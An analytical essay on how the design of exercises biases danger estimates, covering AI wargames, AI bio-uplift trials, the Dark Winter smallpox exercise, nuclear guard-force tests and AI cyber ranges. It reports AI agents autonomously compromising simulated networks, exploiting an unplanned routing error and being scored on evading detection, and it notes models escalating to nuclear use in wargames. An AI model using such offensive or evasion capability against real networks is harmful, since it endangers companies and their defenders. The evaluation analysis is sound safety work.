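The study is weak evidence of how people would respond, because no people played. Few of the human teams in the International Crisis War Game used nuclear weapons. At least one side used them in 95% of Payne's games, and no model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The two exercises differ far too much for this comparison to measure a gap between people and models. Still, models that never conceded are a poor basis for predicting what a frightened cabinet would do as an ultimatum expired.

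Someone who had watched GPT-5.2 only in the games without deadlines would have thought it unusually restrained. Payne recommends testing models under different time pressures as well as in different scenarios.

### Time limits in studies of AI and biology

Researchers have also used staged exercises to test whether AI would help someone plan or carry out biological work. They usually give one group an AI model and another only the internet, and call the difference in performance "uplift".

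*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), an early study from the American research organisation RAND, tested language models available in the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three people played attackers in four invented scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, while two also had a language model. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each person could work on it for up to 80 hours. Eight experts then scored the plans' feasibility from 1 to 9.

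The plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). With so few teams, the study could have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published scores, runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better.

Could the time allowed have hidden a benefit? Suppose a task takes T hours without AI and a model makes people s times as fast, so they need only T/s. A time limit of L hours will show a difference in who finishes only if:

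T/s ≤ L < T

An 80-hour exercise that records only whether each group finishes can hide the benefit of a model that halves the time a task takes. The groups with and without the model will both finish a task that takes 60 hours without help, and neither will finish one that takes 400. The benefit will show only if the task takes between 80 and 160 hours without help.

Either kind of problem could have occurred at RAND. A member of one team remarked that the model "just saves time", and the time saved would not have affected the score if the internet-only team had time to catch up. But none of the plans was satisfactory, so the task may have been too hard for anyone to complete in 80 hours, the equivalent of two weeks of full-time work, which the teams spread over seven weeks.

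But the time limit is probably not the main explanation. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, and some users of the other said that checking its answers slowed them down. Team members' skills also seemed to matter more than having a model. Mouton and colleagues accept that limits in the study's design, or the participants' lack of expertise, could have produced a null result even if the models were dangerous. The models tested are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

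In a computer-based trial published in March 2026, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley gave biosecurity questions to novices, some of whom could use several leading AI models. Zhang reports that the novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only internet search.

A time limit can exaggerate a benefit like this. If a test ends after one hour, a person who would have found the right answer in three is marked wrong, so a gap in accuracy may partly be a gap in speed. Speed still helps an attacker in a hurry, but it matters less to one who can spend months reading. Researchers could separate speed from accuracy by recording accuracy at several points and checking whether the gap closes. The contrast with the RAND result probably has other causes too, including much better models and a different task.

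Neither study tested whether people could do practical laboratory work, which takes manual skills that are hard to learn from text. Researchers have since begun randomised trials in which novices work in a laboratory with or without AI. In these trials, a model can help someone choose the next step but cannot make cells grow faster, so the length of the trial limits how often participants can try again.

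Suppose access to a model raises the chance that one attempt succeeds from 10% to 15%. After one attempt, the groups with and without the model differ by only 5 percentage points, which a small trial would probably miss. After four attempts, the success rates are 34% without the model and 48% with it. After twenty, they are 88% and 96%, and the gap has narrowed again. A null result could therefore mean that the model doesn't help, that participants had too few attempts, or that they had so many that nearly everyone succeeded. Counting the attempts each person needed would help to tell these cases apart.

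Longer trials are not always better either, because the AI model may change before the last participant finishes. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners, in which the emerging solutions included test systems that track versions.

### Matching the time allowed to the attacker

Zhang proposes that researchers decide which attacker they are studying before they set the conditions. He profiles attackers by their skill with AI, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. The five levels for time are less than a day, a day to a week, a week to a month, one to six months, and longer. His examples include a criminal group of five that wants quick money and gives itself a week at most, and a radicalised researcher who works alone for several months. A two-week study would allow more time than the group would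 use and less than the researcher would.

Zhang bases the levels partly on records of real attacks. Among 272 terrorist cases in the United States with usable dates, a quarter took up to 20 days to plan and another quarter took more than 285. For computer intrusions that the security company Mandiant investigated, the median time from break-in to detection in 2025 was 14 days. About 42% were detected within a week, and about 12% went undetected for more than six months. A one-week network test would therefore be shorter than most of these intrusions, and a 12-week test would be longer than most.

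Zhang points out that the terrorism data cover preparation, while the intrusion data start only once the attacker is inside. The intrusion data also omit attackers who have not yet been caught, so the true times are probably longer. The figures are a reasonable basis for choosing between a week and three months, but not between ten weeks and twelve.

Zhang also recommends allowing for warm-up time, because participants may spend the start of a study learning its software. If that takes 30 minutes, it takes up a quarter of a two-hour session but less than 1% of an 80-hour one. Learning the software can also bias the comparison if the group with AI has to learn an unfamiliar chat program while the other group uses an ordinary search engine. Letting everyone practise with the software beforehand would remove this handicap. They should not practise the task itself, unless the attacker they represent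 would have done so.

Zhang judged the taxonomy by qualities such as clarity and completeness, and has not shown that studies using it give more accurate results. Still, specifying the attacker in advance helps, because a developer that had committed to studying an attacker with six months to spare could not easily treat a failed one-week attack as reassuring.

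## Assumptions about the defender in disease and guard-force exercises

Even after describing the attacker precisely, the organisers of an exercise have to decide who defends the target, how strong that defender is and whether it expects an attack.

### Ways of representing a defender

Organisers can leave the defender out, fix its behaviour in advance, make it follow rules or let people play it freely. Leaving it out nearly always exaggerates the danger, because nobody can catch Red. The exception is when the defender's real response would itself do harm, as when a hospital shuts down its own computers to stop an intruder.

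A fixed defender does the same thing whatever happens, so the bias depends on what the organisers have it do. *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination* assumes that officials would respond well once they detected a smallpox attack, by isolating patients and vaccinating their contacts. The paper therefore applies its results only to the period before detection.

A rule-based defender reacts to events, but only in ways the designer wrote down. For example, a computer model might remove a quarter of the infectious patients from the community each day. The health workers in such a model never panic or think of anything new. People who play the defender freely can do both, though organisers still decide what information and resources they get.

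| Defender in the exercise | Likely effect on the apparent danger |
|---|---|
| Absent | Overstates it, unless the real response would do harm |
| Fixed to respond badly | Overstates it |
| Fixed to respond well | Understates it |
| Follows rules | Overstates it if real defenders would improvise; understates it if they would hesitate or make mistakes |
| Free, but warned or reinforced | Understates the danger of a surprise attack |
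| Free, unwarned and at normal strength | Little bias from the defence, but hard to arrange |

Warning the defender can greatly lower Red's success rate. In the company-network example, the rate fell from 38% to 11% when Blue knew the date and watched more closely.

A defender may also learn during an attack. Suppose Red makes three raids. If the guards change nothing, each raid has a 50% chance of success, and Red has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. If the guards learn enough from each raid to halve the next one's chance of success, Red's overall chance falls to 67%. An exercise with a defender that cannot learn would overstate Red's overall chance by about 20 percentage points, unless Red was learning just as fast.

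Whether the defender's initial readiness or ability to learn matters more depends on the attack. An assault on a building can be over in minutes, so the guards' readiness at the start matters far more than anything they learn during it. An epidemic lasts for months, so doctors and officials have time to find out what works.

### Dark Winter

On 22 and 23 June 2001, a group of mostly former senior officials met at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, to play the National Security Council during a simulated smallpox attack. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and Oklahoma's governor, Frank Keating, played himself. According to the organisers' page, the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, the main designers came from the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Studies and the research company ANSER.

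In the scenario, terrorists secretly released smallpox in shopping malls in Oklahoma City, Philadelphia and Atlanta. According to CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002), the main assumptions were that the release infected 3,000 people, that each patient infected ten more, and that only about a fifth of Americans still had any immunity. The players had 12 million doses of vaccine, out of a real stockpile of 15.4 million.

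The designers also decided how the public and the hospitals would behave. In the script for the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), many hospital staff stay home and patients' contacts ignore requests to isolate themselves. A riot at a vaccination site in Philadelphia kills two people. Controllers announced 2,000 cases at the second meeting, set on 15 December, and 16,000 at the third, set a week later. By then the vaccine had run out.

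The players could choose a policy, but control decided whether doctors, governors and the public would carry it out. According to CIDRAP News, the designers did work the players' decisions into the story, but the effect could be limited, as it was with the vaccine. At the first meeting the players chose to vaccinate mainly patients' contacts and essential workers. The briefing had estimated that this policy would leave 8.9 million doses, not counting any new outbreaks. At the second meeting the players were told that political pressure had forced a much wider distribution from 11 December, and that 1.25 million doses remained. Such pressure is plausible, but control made the decision to give in to it, so the shortage is not good evidence of how these players would have managed the stock.

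### Ten infections per patient

The most criticized assumption was that each patient would infect ten others. That number depends on the defender's response as well as on the virus, because a patient whom doctors isolate on the first day of the rash infects fewer people than one who spends a week on an open ward.

Most published estimates of how many people each smallpox patient infects are lower. Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001), most of whom worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), assumed three in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*. According to a chapter published by the National Academies, a patient seldom infected as many as five others, even in winter and spring, when smallpox seemed to spread more easily. *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination* treats two to five as plausible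 for historical outbreaks. J. Michael Lane, who once directed the CDC's smallpox eradication programme, was among the critics who thought the exercise exaggerated the threat, according to *America's bioterror bugaboo*, an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times.

The epidemiologists Gani and Leach estimated that each smallpox patient in a modern industrialised country would infect four to six people in the community, according to CIDRAP News' *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12*. They thought the number might briefly rise to 10 or 12, until doctors recognised the disease and hospitals took precautions.

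At their third meeting, the players saw a projection in which the outbreak grew tenfold in every generation, from 3,000 cases to 3 million by early February, with a million deaths. A "generation" here means everyone infected by the previous group of patients. If each patient infects R others, then:

new cases in generation g = 3,000 × Rᵍ⁻¹

| Infections per patient | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
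|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 throughout | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 5 throughout | 3,000 | 15,000 | 75,000 | 375,000 |
| 3 throughout | 3,000 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |
| 10 at first, then 3 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 | 270,000 |
| 10 at first, then 0.85 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 25,500 | 21,675 |

Replacing ten with three makes the fourth generation 37 times smaller. The last two rows are more useful for judging the exercise because they keep the designers' figure for the first patients and change only what happens after the country learns it is under attack. In the bottom row, the outbreak shrinks from the third generation on. The 0.85 comes from Meltzer and colleagues, who calculated that vaccination alone could end an outbreak within a year only if it reduced spread to about that level.

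They also tested a combined response. If health workers quarantined a quarter of the patients with obvious symptoms each day, and vaccination cut transmission by at least a third, the outbreak would end after a year and about 4,200 cases. That total isn't directly comparable to Dark Winter's 3 million, because the model began with 100 infected people and Dark Winter with 3,000. Scaling it up in proportion gives about 126,000 cases, which would still be a catastrophe, but the outbreak would end.

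Modellers also disagreed about the defence because they made different assumptions about when a smallpox patient becomes infectious. Officials have a fair chance of isolating patients in time if the disease spreads mainly once they are too ill to leave their beds, but isolation comes too late if it spreads while they are still walking around. According to *Smallpox Models as Policy Tools*, modellers interpreted the same statements in the medical literature differently, which produced some of the most striking differences between their results.

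### The designers' reply

Tara O'Toole, one of the designers, defended the figure of ten infections per patient at her 2009 Senate confirmation hearing for a senior post at the Department of Homeland Security (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Nominations of Hon. Tara J. O'Toole and Jeffrey D. Zients*, 2011). She agreed that transmission depends on context. The designers had looked at cases in which travellers brought smallpox back into Europe shortly before its eradication. They kept only outbreaks in which the disease had spread, and only those in winter, since a thinking enemy would attack when the virus spreads best. The six that remained gave a 95% confidence interval of 9.3 to 17.3 infections per patient, so she considered ten conservative.

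It is reasonable to assume that an intelligent attacker would choose winter. Excluding outbreaks with little or no spread is harder to justify because, as O'Toole herself explained, doctors had contained them by recognising the disease and isolating the patients. The designers had in effect measured spread where the defence had failed and used the result to represent an average defence. Across 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War, the median for the first generation was two infections per patient, and most outbreaks had fewer than five cases. First-generation rates ranged from 0 to 38, however, so ten was possible.

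Her better argument was that most American doctors in 2001 had never seen smallpox and would not have been looking for it, and that 42% of the population had never been vaccinated against it. This makes a high figure believable for the first patients. It is a much weaker reason to keep the figure at ten for two more generations, after every hospital in the country had heard about the outbreak.

O'Toole also told the senators that the transmission rate "does not change the scenario in any way". She was partly right. Meltzer and colleagues found that past outbreaks took a median of 2,155 vaccine doses per case to stop. By that measure, 12 million doses would cover about 5,600 cases. Even with three infections per patient, the first two generations would produce 12,000 cases and require some 26 million doses, so the players would still have run short. The median may be too high for a large epidemic,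 since frightened cities vaccinate far more people than necessary. New York immunised 6.35 million in 1947 in response to a single case. But the transmission rate does change the projection of 3 million cases, the number people were most likely to remember.

*Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) states that the exercise was meant to examine the challenges senior policymakers would face in a bioterrorist attack, and that its assumptions about the size of the attack and its spread were not definitive predictions. The script describes the projected case numbers as "highly speculative". According to the paper, 3 million cases was a worst case that would follow only if no more vaccine arrived and broad containment measures proved impossible. The health experts in the scenario expected to contain the epidemic.

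For that purpose the exercise worked well. A weak defence gave the players hard decisions to make, and their confusion was real. Keating said he had learned of a danger to his state that he had known nothing about. State and federal officials argued over who controlled the vaccine, and some players called for quarantining whole areas before they understood what that would involve. These observations hold whether the exercise assumes that each patient infects three people or ten.

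The exercise was also meant to persuade. Lakoff's *Unprepared* describes it as a teaching tool at a time when advocates of biodefence were trying to convince officials that the threat was serious. Pitt Med reports that Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes and asked for a briefing shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The exercise gave officials good reason to conclude that the country lacked vaccine and spare hospital beds, but its toll of a million deaths was less reliable as a forecast because the designers had not allowed the defender to improve.

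Some of the same people later used a lower figure in Atlantic Storm, a smallpox exercise held in January 2005. Each first-generation patient infected three others, according to the UPMC Center for Biosecurity's *Assumptions* (2005). The designers needed a closing video that showed the result of the players' decisions, so they had to guess those decisions in advance. They acknowledged that the players might have chosen differently.

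A designer can calculate how strong the defence would need to be instead of guessing how strong it is. *Logistics of community smallpox control* simulated many possible epidemics and calculated how many contacts health workers would need to trace and vaccinate each day to keep every outbreak below 500 cases. A health department can compare that number with what its own staff could handle. The comparison should be local because public health services vary in strength from place to place. Barrett criticises Dark Winter for overlooking this variation when it drew on Yugoslavia's 1972 outbreak, which mainly affected marginalised Kosovan Albanians who already had relatively little public health provision.

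### The design basis threat

Mock assaults on American nuclear sites have the opposite problem, because the defenders know that an attack is coming and roughly how large it can be. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's design basis threat limits the forces and equipment Red may use. The public part of the rule describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill and die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may also have an insider's help and vehicle bombs. The exact number of attackers and the details of their equipment are secret. The Energy Department, which owns the country's nuclear weapons plants, sets a separate threat for its own sites.

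Such a limit is unavoidable, since no private company can be expected to defeat an army. But beating the permitted force doesn't show that a plant could beat one twice the size. The limit can also depend on the defender's abilities. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that the commission had changed its draft threat after hearing from the nuclear industry. It found that this created the appearance that some changes were based on what the industry thought it could reasonably defend against rather than on what terrorists might do. If regulators choose the attackers partly because the guards can beat them, that choice produces a high pass rate.

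### Advance notice

The commission gives plants notice partly for safety, because a real guard might mistake a mock attacker for a terrorist and shoot. Plants also need time to change shifts and bring people in for the second guard force.

Both reasons justify telling managers the date, but not telling the participating guards where the attack will come or letting managers strengthen the defence. In 2003 the Government Accountability Office found that plants had added guards or barriers for the exercises. The attackers had no training in terrorist tactics and carried unrealistic weapons. These choices all favoured the defence, so the results probably understated the danger on an ordinary day, even though inspectors aimed their scenarios at suspected weak points.

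The commission then redesigned the programme. It shortened the notice to about two or three months, introduced a specially trained attacking team and had both sides use laser equipment to record hits. In 2005 Congress required an exercise at each plant at least every three years. These reforms improved Red's realism more than Blue's. Two months' notice still gives operators time to rehearse, repair a faulty camera and put their best people on the right shift. The commission plans to switch to observing exercises that operators run themselves, which could increase this bias if operators gain more say over the date and the scenario.

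### The Y-12 tests

The Energy Department's Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores and processes highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. In June 2003 its guards defeated all four mock attacks, though computer simulations had predicted that they would lose at least two. The site's manager became suspicious and asked for an inquiry.

The Energy Department's inspector general reported in January 2004 that two guards had seen the computer simulations of the four scenarios shortly before the test. The inspector general therefore judged the test results unreliable. Simulations are often wrong, so four wins alone would not have proved cheating. But with two guards having seen the plans, nobody could tell whether the guards beat the predictions because the simulations were too pessimistic or because of that advance knowledge.

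Guards also told the inspectors about practices going back to the 1980s. Some said they had learned in advance which building and even which wall the attackers would target. Others described managers replacing weaker guards with stronger ones, or guards tampering with the sensors that recorded laser hits so that they could not "die". Each practice would have made the guards seem better at defending the site than they were. The inspector general relied on interviews for much of this history, so it is uncertain how often each practice occurred.

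Unlike advance notice, which is part of the official design, these practices are cheating, but they distort the result in a similar way. A guard who knows when the attack will come can be alert for it, and one who also knows which wall Red will attack can wait behind it. Suppose guards have to cover four walls and stop 50% of attacks when they don't know which wall Red will choose, but 95% when they do. They would stop four attacks in a row about 6% of the time without the leak and 81% of the time with it.

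A later break-in at Y-12 gave some indication of how well its defenses worked on an ordinary night. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences, reached the building where the uranium was stored, and painted slogans on the outside before a guard confronted them. The inspector general found that cameras had been out of order and that guards had been slow to react to alarms. A break-in by three unarmed protesters is poor evidence of how the guards would have fought a trained assault team. But the guards failed earlier, when they had to notice that something was happening, and an announced exercise hardly tests that.

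That autumn, inspectors found a copy of a written security test, with the answers, in a guards' patrol vehicle at the same plant. The department had tried to limit such material to a few trusted people, but some of them worked closely with those taking the test.

Sites can measure ordinary readiness more cheaply than with a full mock assault. A supervisor can set off one fence alarm at an unannounced hour and time the response, without mock weapons or a second guard force. Fifty such trials over a year would show how often guards notice the alarm and how quickly they arrive, and the announced exercise could be reserved for testing how well they fight.

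## AI cyber attack tests with and without a defender

The guards in the nuclear exercises knew that an attack was coming, but in most tests of whether AI models can break into computer networks, nobody defends the network. These tests usually take place on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks.

### How a range tests a model

The organisers connect an AI agent to the network and give it a starting position and a goal. The agent types commands and reads the results until it succeeds or runs out of tokens or time. It might start outside the network, or inside it, like a criminal who has already tricked an employee. The goal is usually to take control of certain machines, or to retrieve a file or password that proves the agent got in. In a simpler "capture-the-flag" challenge, the agent exploits a weakness in a target system to find hidden text, whereas a range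 requires a long chain of such steps across many machines.

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that people would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of its ten runs, each limited to 100 million tokens.

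The scoring method affects how far Mythos Preview appears to lead other models. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in the attack (69%), while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 (50%). Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 30% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 never did. The share of finished attacks matters more to a company that fears a complete takeover, but it magnifies small differences in skill. If every step were equally hard, an agent with a 96% chance of completing each step would finish the attack 27% of the time, and one with a 99% chance would finish it 72% of the time.

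A chain of stages can also hide a model's later-stage abilities, because a model that gets stuck early never reaches the later stages. Mythos Preview never finished Cooling Tower, a range that AISI built around the computers that run industrial machinery. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is poor evidence about whether it could attack the machinery. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version of the model finished Cooling Tower in three of ten runs and The Last Ones in six of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones may be luck, since two equally good versions that each finished a little under half of their runs would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time.

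### Planted and unplanted routes

The Last Ones contains an attack route that its builders planted for models to find. This guarantees that the attack is possible, so the organisers can attribute a failure to the agent or its budget. Success shows that the agent can find and follow a planted route, but not how many real networks have an exploitable one. On a network without a planted route, success is more impressive, but failure is harder to interpret because there may have been no way in.

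AISI's Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, has no planted route to the goal. AISI spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the reviewers found no complete path to the goal. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the range's protections, which include a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software that blocks suspicious activity automatically.

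The agents started on an attacker's machine with no passwords for the company's network. They had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research department's main administrator account, which would give them control of its Windows systems. AISI gave them that objective but no hints, and published the results in December 2026.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
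|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. It had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy.

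GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs but could still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of the same result. The gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, however, is much too large to be luck. The Astra models' successes also show that the network had a way in. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, nobody could have told whether it failed because it was too weak or because there was no way in.

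### The routing error

An error in the range's router let the Astra models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI describing this unintended starting point as "assumed compromise".

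The error had much the same effect as the free password in the company-network example, though the agents still had to get every login themselves. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once they can reach a company's internal servers, but only weak evidence of whether they could get that far.

Real companies also misconfigure routers, and AISI's own review missed this error, so an accidental opening like this is plausible. But one mistake in one range doesn't show how common such openings are. AISI plans to correct the error and test models starting from both outside and inside the network. Comparing the results would show how much protection the outer defences add.

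### What the two ranges left out

Neither range had a security team watching for intruders. In The Last Ones, an agent also faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. Zero Energy's security software could block some attacks, but nobody was there to investigate a warning or disconnect a machine.

The table compares the conditions of the tests with an unaided criminal's attack on a real company.

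| Condition | Range | Effect on the apparent danger |
|---|---|---|
| No security team | Both | Overstates it |
| No penalty for setting off alarms | The Last Ones | Overstates it |
| OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off | Zero Energy | Overstates it for a criminal who uses the public model |
| Router let agents reach internal servers | Zero Energy | Overstates it, unless the criminal already has a way in |
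| Credential Guard, which protects stored Windows logins, switched off | Zero Energy | Overstates it for companies that use this feature |
| No security updates from September 2026 onwards | Zero Energy | Overstates it for companies that update promptly |
| Small network with no cloud services, real staff or forgotten old systems | Zero Energy | Could go either way |
| No internet access | Zero Energy | Understates it |
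| Limited tokens and no human guidance | Both | Understates it for a skilled criminal who can pay for more |

Leaving out staff and old systems could make Red's task easier or harder. An employee might fall for a trick or report something odd, and a forgotten server might give Red an easy way in. A larger network gives Red more openings to try but also more to search.

Disabling the safeguards was reasonable because AISI wanted to measure what the models could do, not how well OpenAI's filters work. A criminal using the public version would have to bypass those filters, but that obstacle may not last because anyone can run an open-weight model without the developer's filters. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open models with comparable hacking ability during 2027.

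### Why AISI still treats its results as a lower bound

Although many of the conditions helped the attacker, AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The phrase makes sense as a description of the models' abilities, because a model that has solved a network has shown that it can, and better preparation could only add to its abilities. AISI thinks a larger budget, a human guide or better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of its work) could improve the results. On The Last Ones, scores were still rising when the runs reached their token limit. AISI also says the new behaviour on Zero Energy suggests abilities beyond those it reported, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

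The chance that such a model would succeed against a particular company is a separate matter and could be below 100%, because a security team could reduce it a great deal without making the model any less capable. Haigh similarly wrote that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

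He also thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves. This is a reasonable inference, because the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. But it depends on the NCSC's knowledge of how badly companies defend themselves as well as on the test, and he doesn't estimate how many companies are at risk.

### Adding a chance of expulsion

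A simple calculation shows how much a missing security team could matter. Suppose Red never makes a mistake, but at each of 32 steps Blue has a 3% chance of noticing Red and expelling it. The chance that Red finishes is:

0.97³² = 38%

The same agent would score 100% on an undefended range. If it finished only 30% of undefended runs, as Mythos Preview did in April, the security team would cut its success rate to about 11%.

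The 38% applies to one attempt. If Red can start again after each expulsion and Blue learns nothing, Red will probably get through within a few attempts. If Blue investigates each intrusion and becomes twice as likely to catch Red at every step of the next one, further attempts soon stop improving Red's chances.

| Attempts allowed | Blue learns nothing | Blue's chance per step doubles after each expulsion |
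|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 2 | 61% | 46% |
| 3 | 76% | 47% |
| 5 | 91% | 47% |

A test that allows one attempt would understate the danger from a gang that keeps trying against a defender that doesn't remember earlier attacks. Repeating the exercise from a clean start does not solve this, because Blue begins each run with no memory of the last. The organisers would have to keep the same defender and network and let Red come back. Red might also learn, which would offset some of Blue's gains.

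Undefended tests also don't show how much speed helps an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both have perfect records on Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 27 hours shorter. If a security team had a 3% chance of expelling an intruder each hour, an attack lasting 15.4 hours would succeed 63% of the time and one lasting 42.6 hours only 27% of the time. At a 63% success rate, an attacker who could start again would need 1.6 runs on average, at a computing cost of roughly $270 or less. Losing access to the target might deter a gang, but that cost would not.

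These rates are invented, and real detection varies more from step to step because some steps make far more noise than others. A careful agent could also slow down or choose quieter methods. An agent that faces no penalty for setting off alarms has no reason to do either, so its behaviour on an undefended range is also a poor guide to how easily a security team would notice it.

### Dynamic Cyber Ranges

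*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) measured the effect of an AI defender by having an AI agent attack the same networks with and without one. The attacker received an entry point and objectives but no script. The defender could repair weaknesses, watch for intruders and respond during the attack.

They tried three ways of deploying the defence: one agent on a machine at a critical point in the network, a separate agent on every machine, or one central agent with full administrative control of all the machines. On MHBench, an open-source range, each session lasted 60 minutes and the score was the share of hidden flags that the attacker captured. On commercial ranges from the company CYBER RANGES, sessions had no time limit and the score was the number of machines the attacker fully controlled.

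In the headline result, attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time without a defender and 0–55% with one. The two ranges cover different sets of networks, so the paired results are more informative. The 41% comes from adding up flags across eight undefended MHBench networks, some of which the attacker could not fully solve.

| Network | Attacker alone | Against the defender |
|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines | All flags | No flags |
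| MHBench, 30 machines | All flags | No flags |
| Military intelligence scenario | 16 machines | No machines |
| Enterprise scenario | 11 of 13 machines | 45% fewer machines, and progress three times slower |

A 45% fall matches a drop from 11 machines lost without a defender to six lost with one. The 55% in the headline would then be six as a share of those 11 machines. Six machines are 46% of the whole network.

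When a smaller model called alias2-mini defended the enterprise scenario, the attacker again took 11 of 13 machines (85%), which is outside the headline range for defended networks. Alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than the frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and removed malware that Opus had left in place. But it did not change the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out of its own systems. Measuring detection speed is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether the defender can remove the attacker.

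Four networks are a small sample, and the MHBench zeros come from the most effective of the three ways of deploying the defence. Choosing the best result after seeing all three tends to exaggerate how well a typical defence would do. The number of times each contest is repeated also matters because, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues note, AI agents behave differently on every run. An attacker that lost three times in a row could still have a true chance of success as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level.

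The central defender also had full control of every machine, so it could log in anywhere and apply the same security settings to the whole network at once. Few real companies would give one program that much authority, partly because an attacker who took it over would control everything. There were also no customers or colleagues to complain when the defender switched off a service they needed. Both conditions make the defence look stronger than it would be in an ordinary company.

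A head start for the defender could matter even more. On MHBench, Opus took 4 to 15 minutes to finish its first round of repairs, up to a quarter of the session. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe attacker and defender as working concurrently. If the defender starts a few minutes early, the attacker may never find the original weaknesses. Starting both together would resemble a company calling for help during a break-in, while starting the defender early would resemble a company that already has one at work.

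The experiment also cannot fully distinguish attacks that failed because the defender caught the attacker from those that failed because the defender had already repaired the hole the attacker would have used. Repairs could explain much of the defenders' success on MHBench, where alias2-mini blocked as many flags as Opus despite capturing none as the attacker. On the military scenario, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit security measures already in place with sustaining alias2-mini's defence. A third version of each test, in which a defender repairs the network and then leaves, would show how much live defence adds.

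Commercial interests are another reason for caution. The researchers include employees of CYBER RANGES, which sells exercises to armed forces and companies, and of Alias Robotics, whose name the smaller model shares. Both companies could benefit from the conclusions that undefended ranges are becoming too easy and that a small model on a customer's own computers can defend a network. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the tests that used CYBER RANGES scenarios, because those scenarios are not public. But the researchers reported alias2-mini's failure in detail, which counts in their favour.

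Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that a range with an AI defender will stay difficult as AI improves, because the defender will improve too. But that would make its scores harder to compare over time. If attackers succeeded 30% of the time in two consecutive years, both sides might have become far more capable, and companies still using the first year's defences would be in greater danger. Organisers could detect this by also testing new attackers against an old defender.

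### Evading detection

Separate tests suggest that models have improved less at avoiding detection than at breaking in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on short tasks that each test one kind of skill.

| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
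| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

In the Zero Energy test, where nobody was monitoring for attacks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If Astra is barely better than Sol at evading detection, the danger to a company with a good security team may have risen by less than these results suggest. Short evasion tasks are only indirect evidence of how a model would fare against a live security team, which can change its methods, follow up a faint clue or miss an obvious one.

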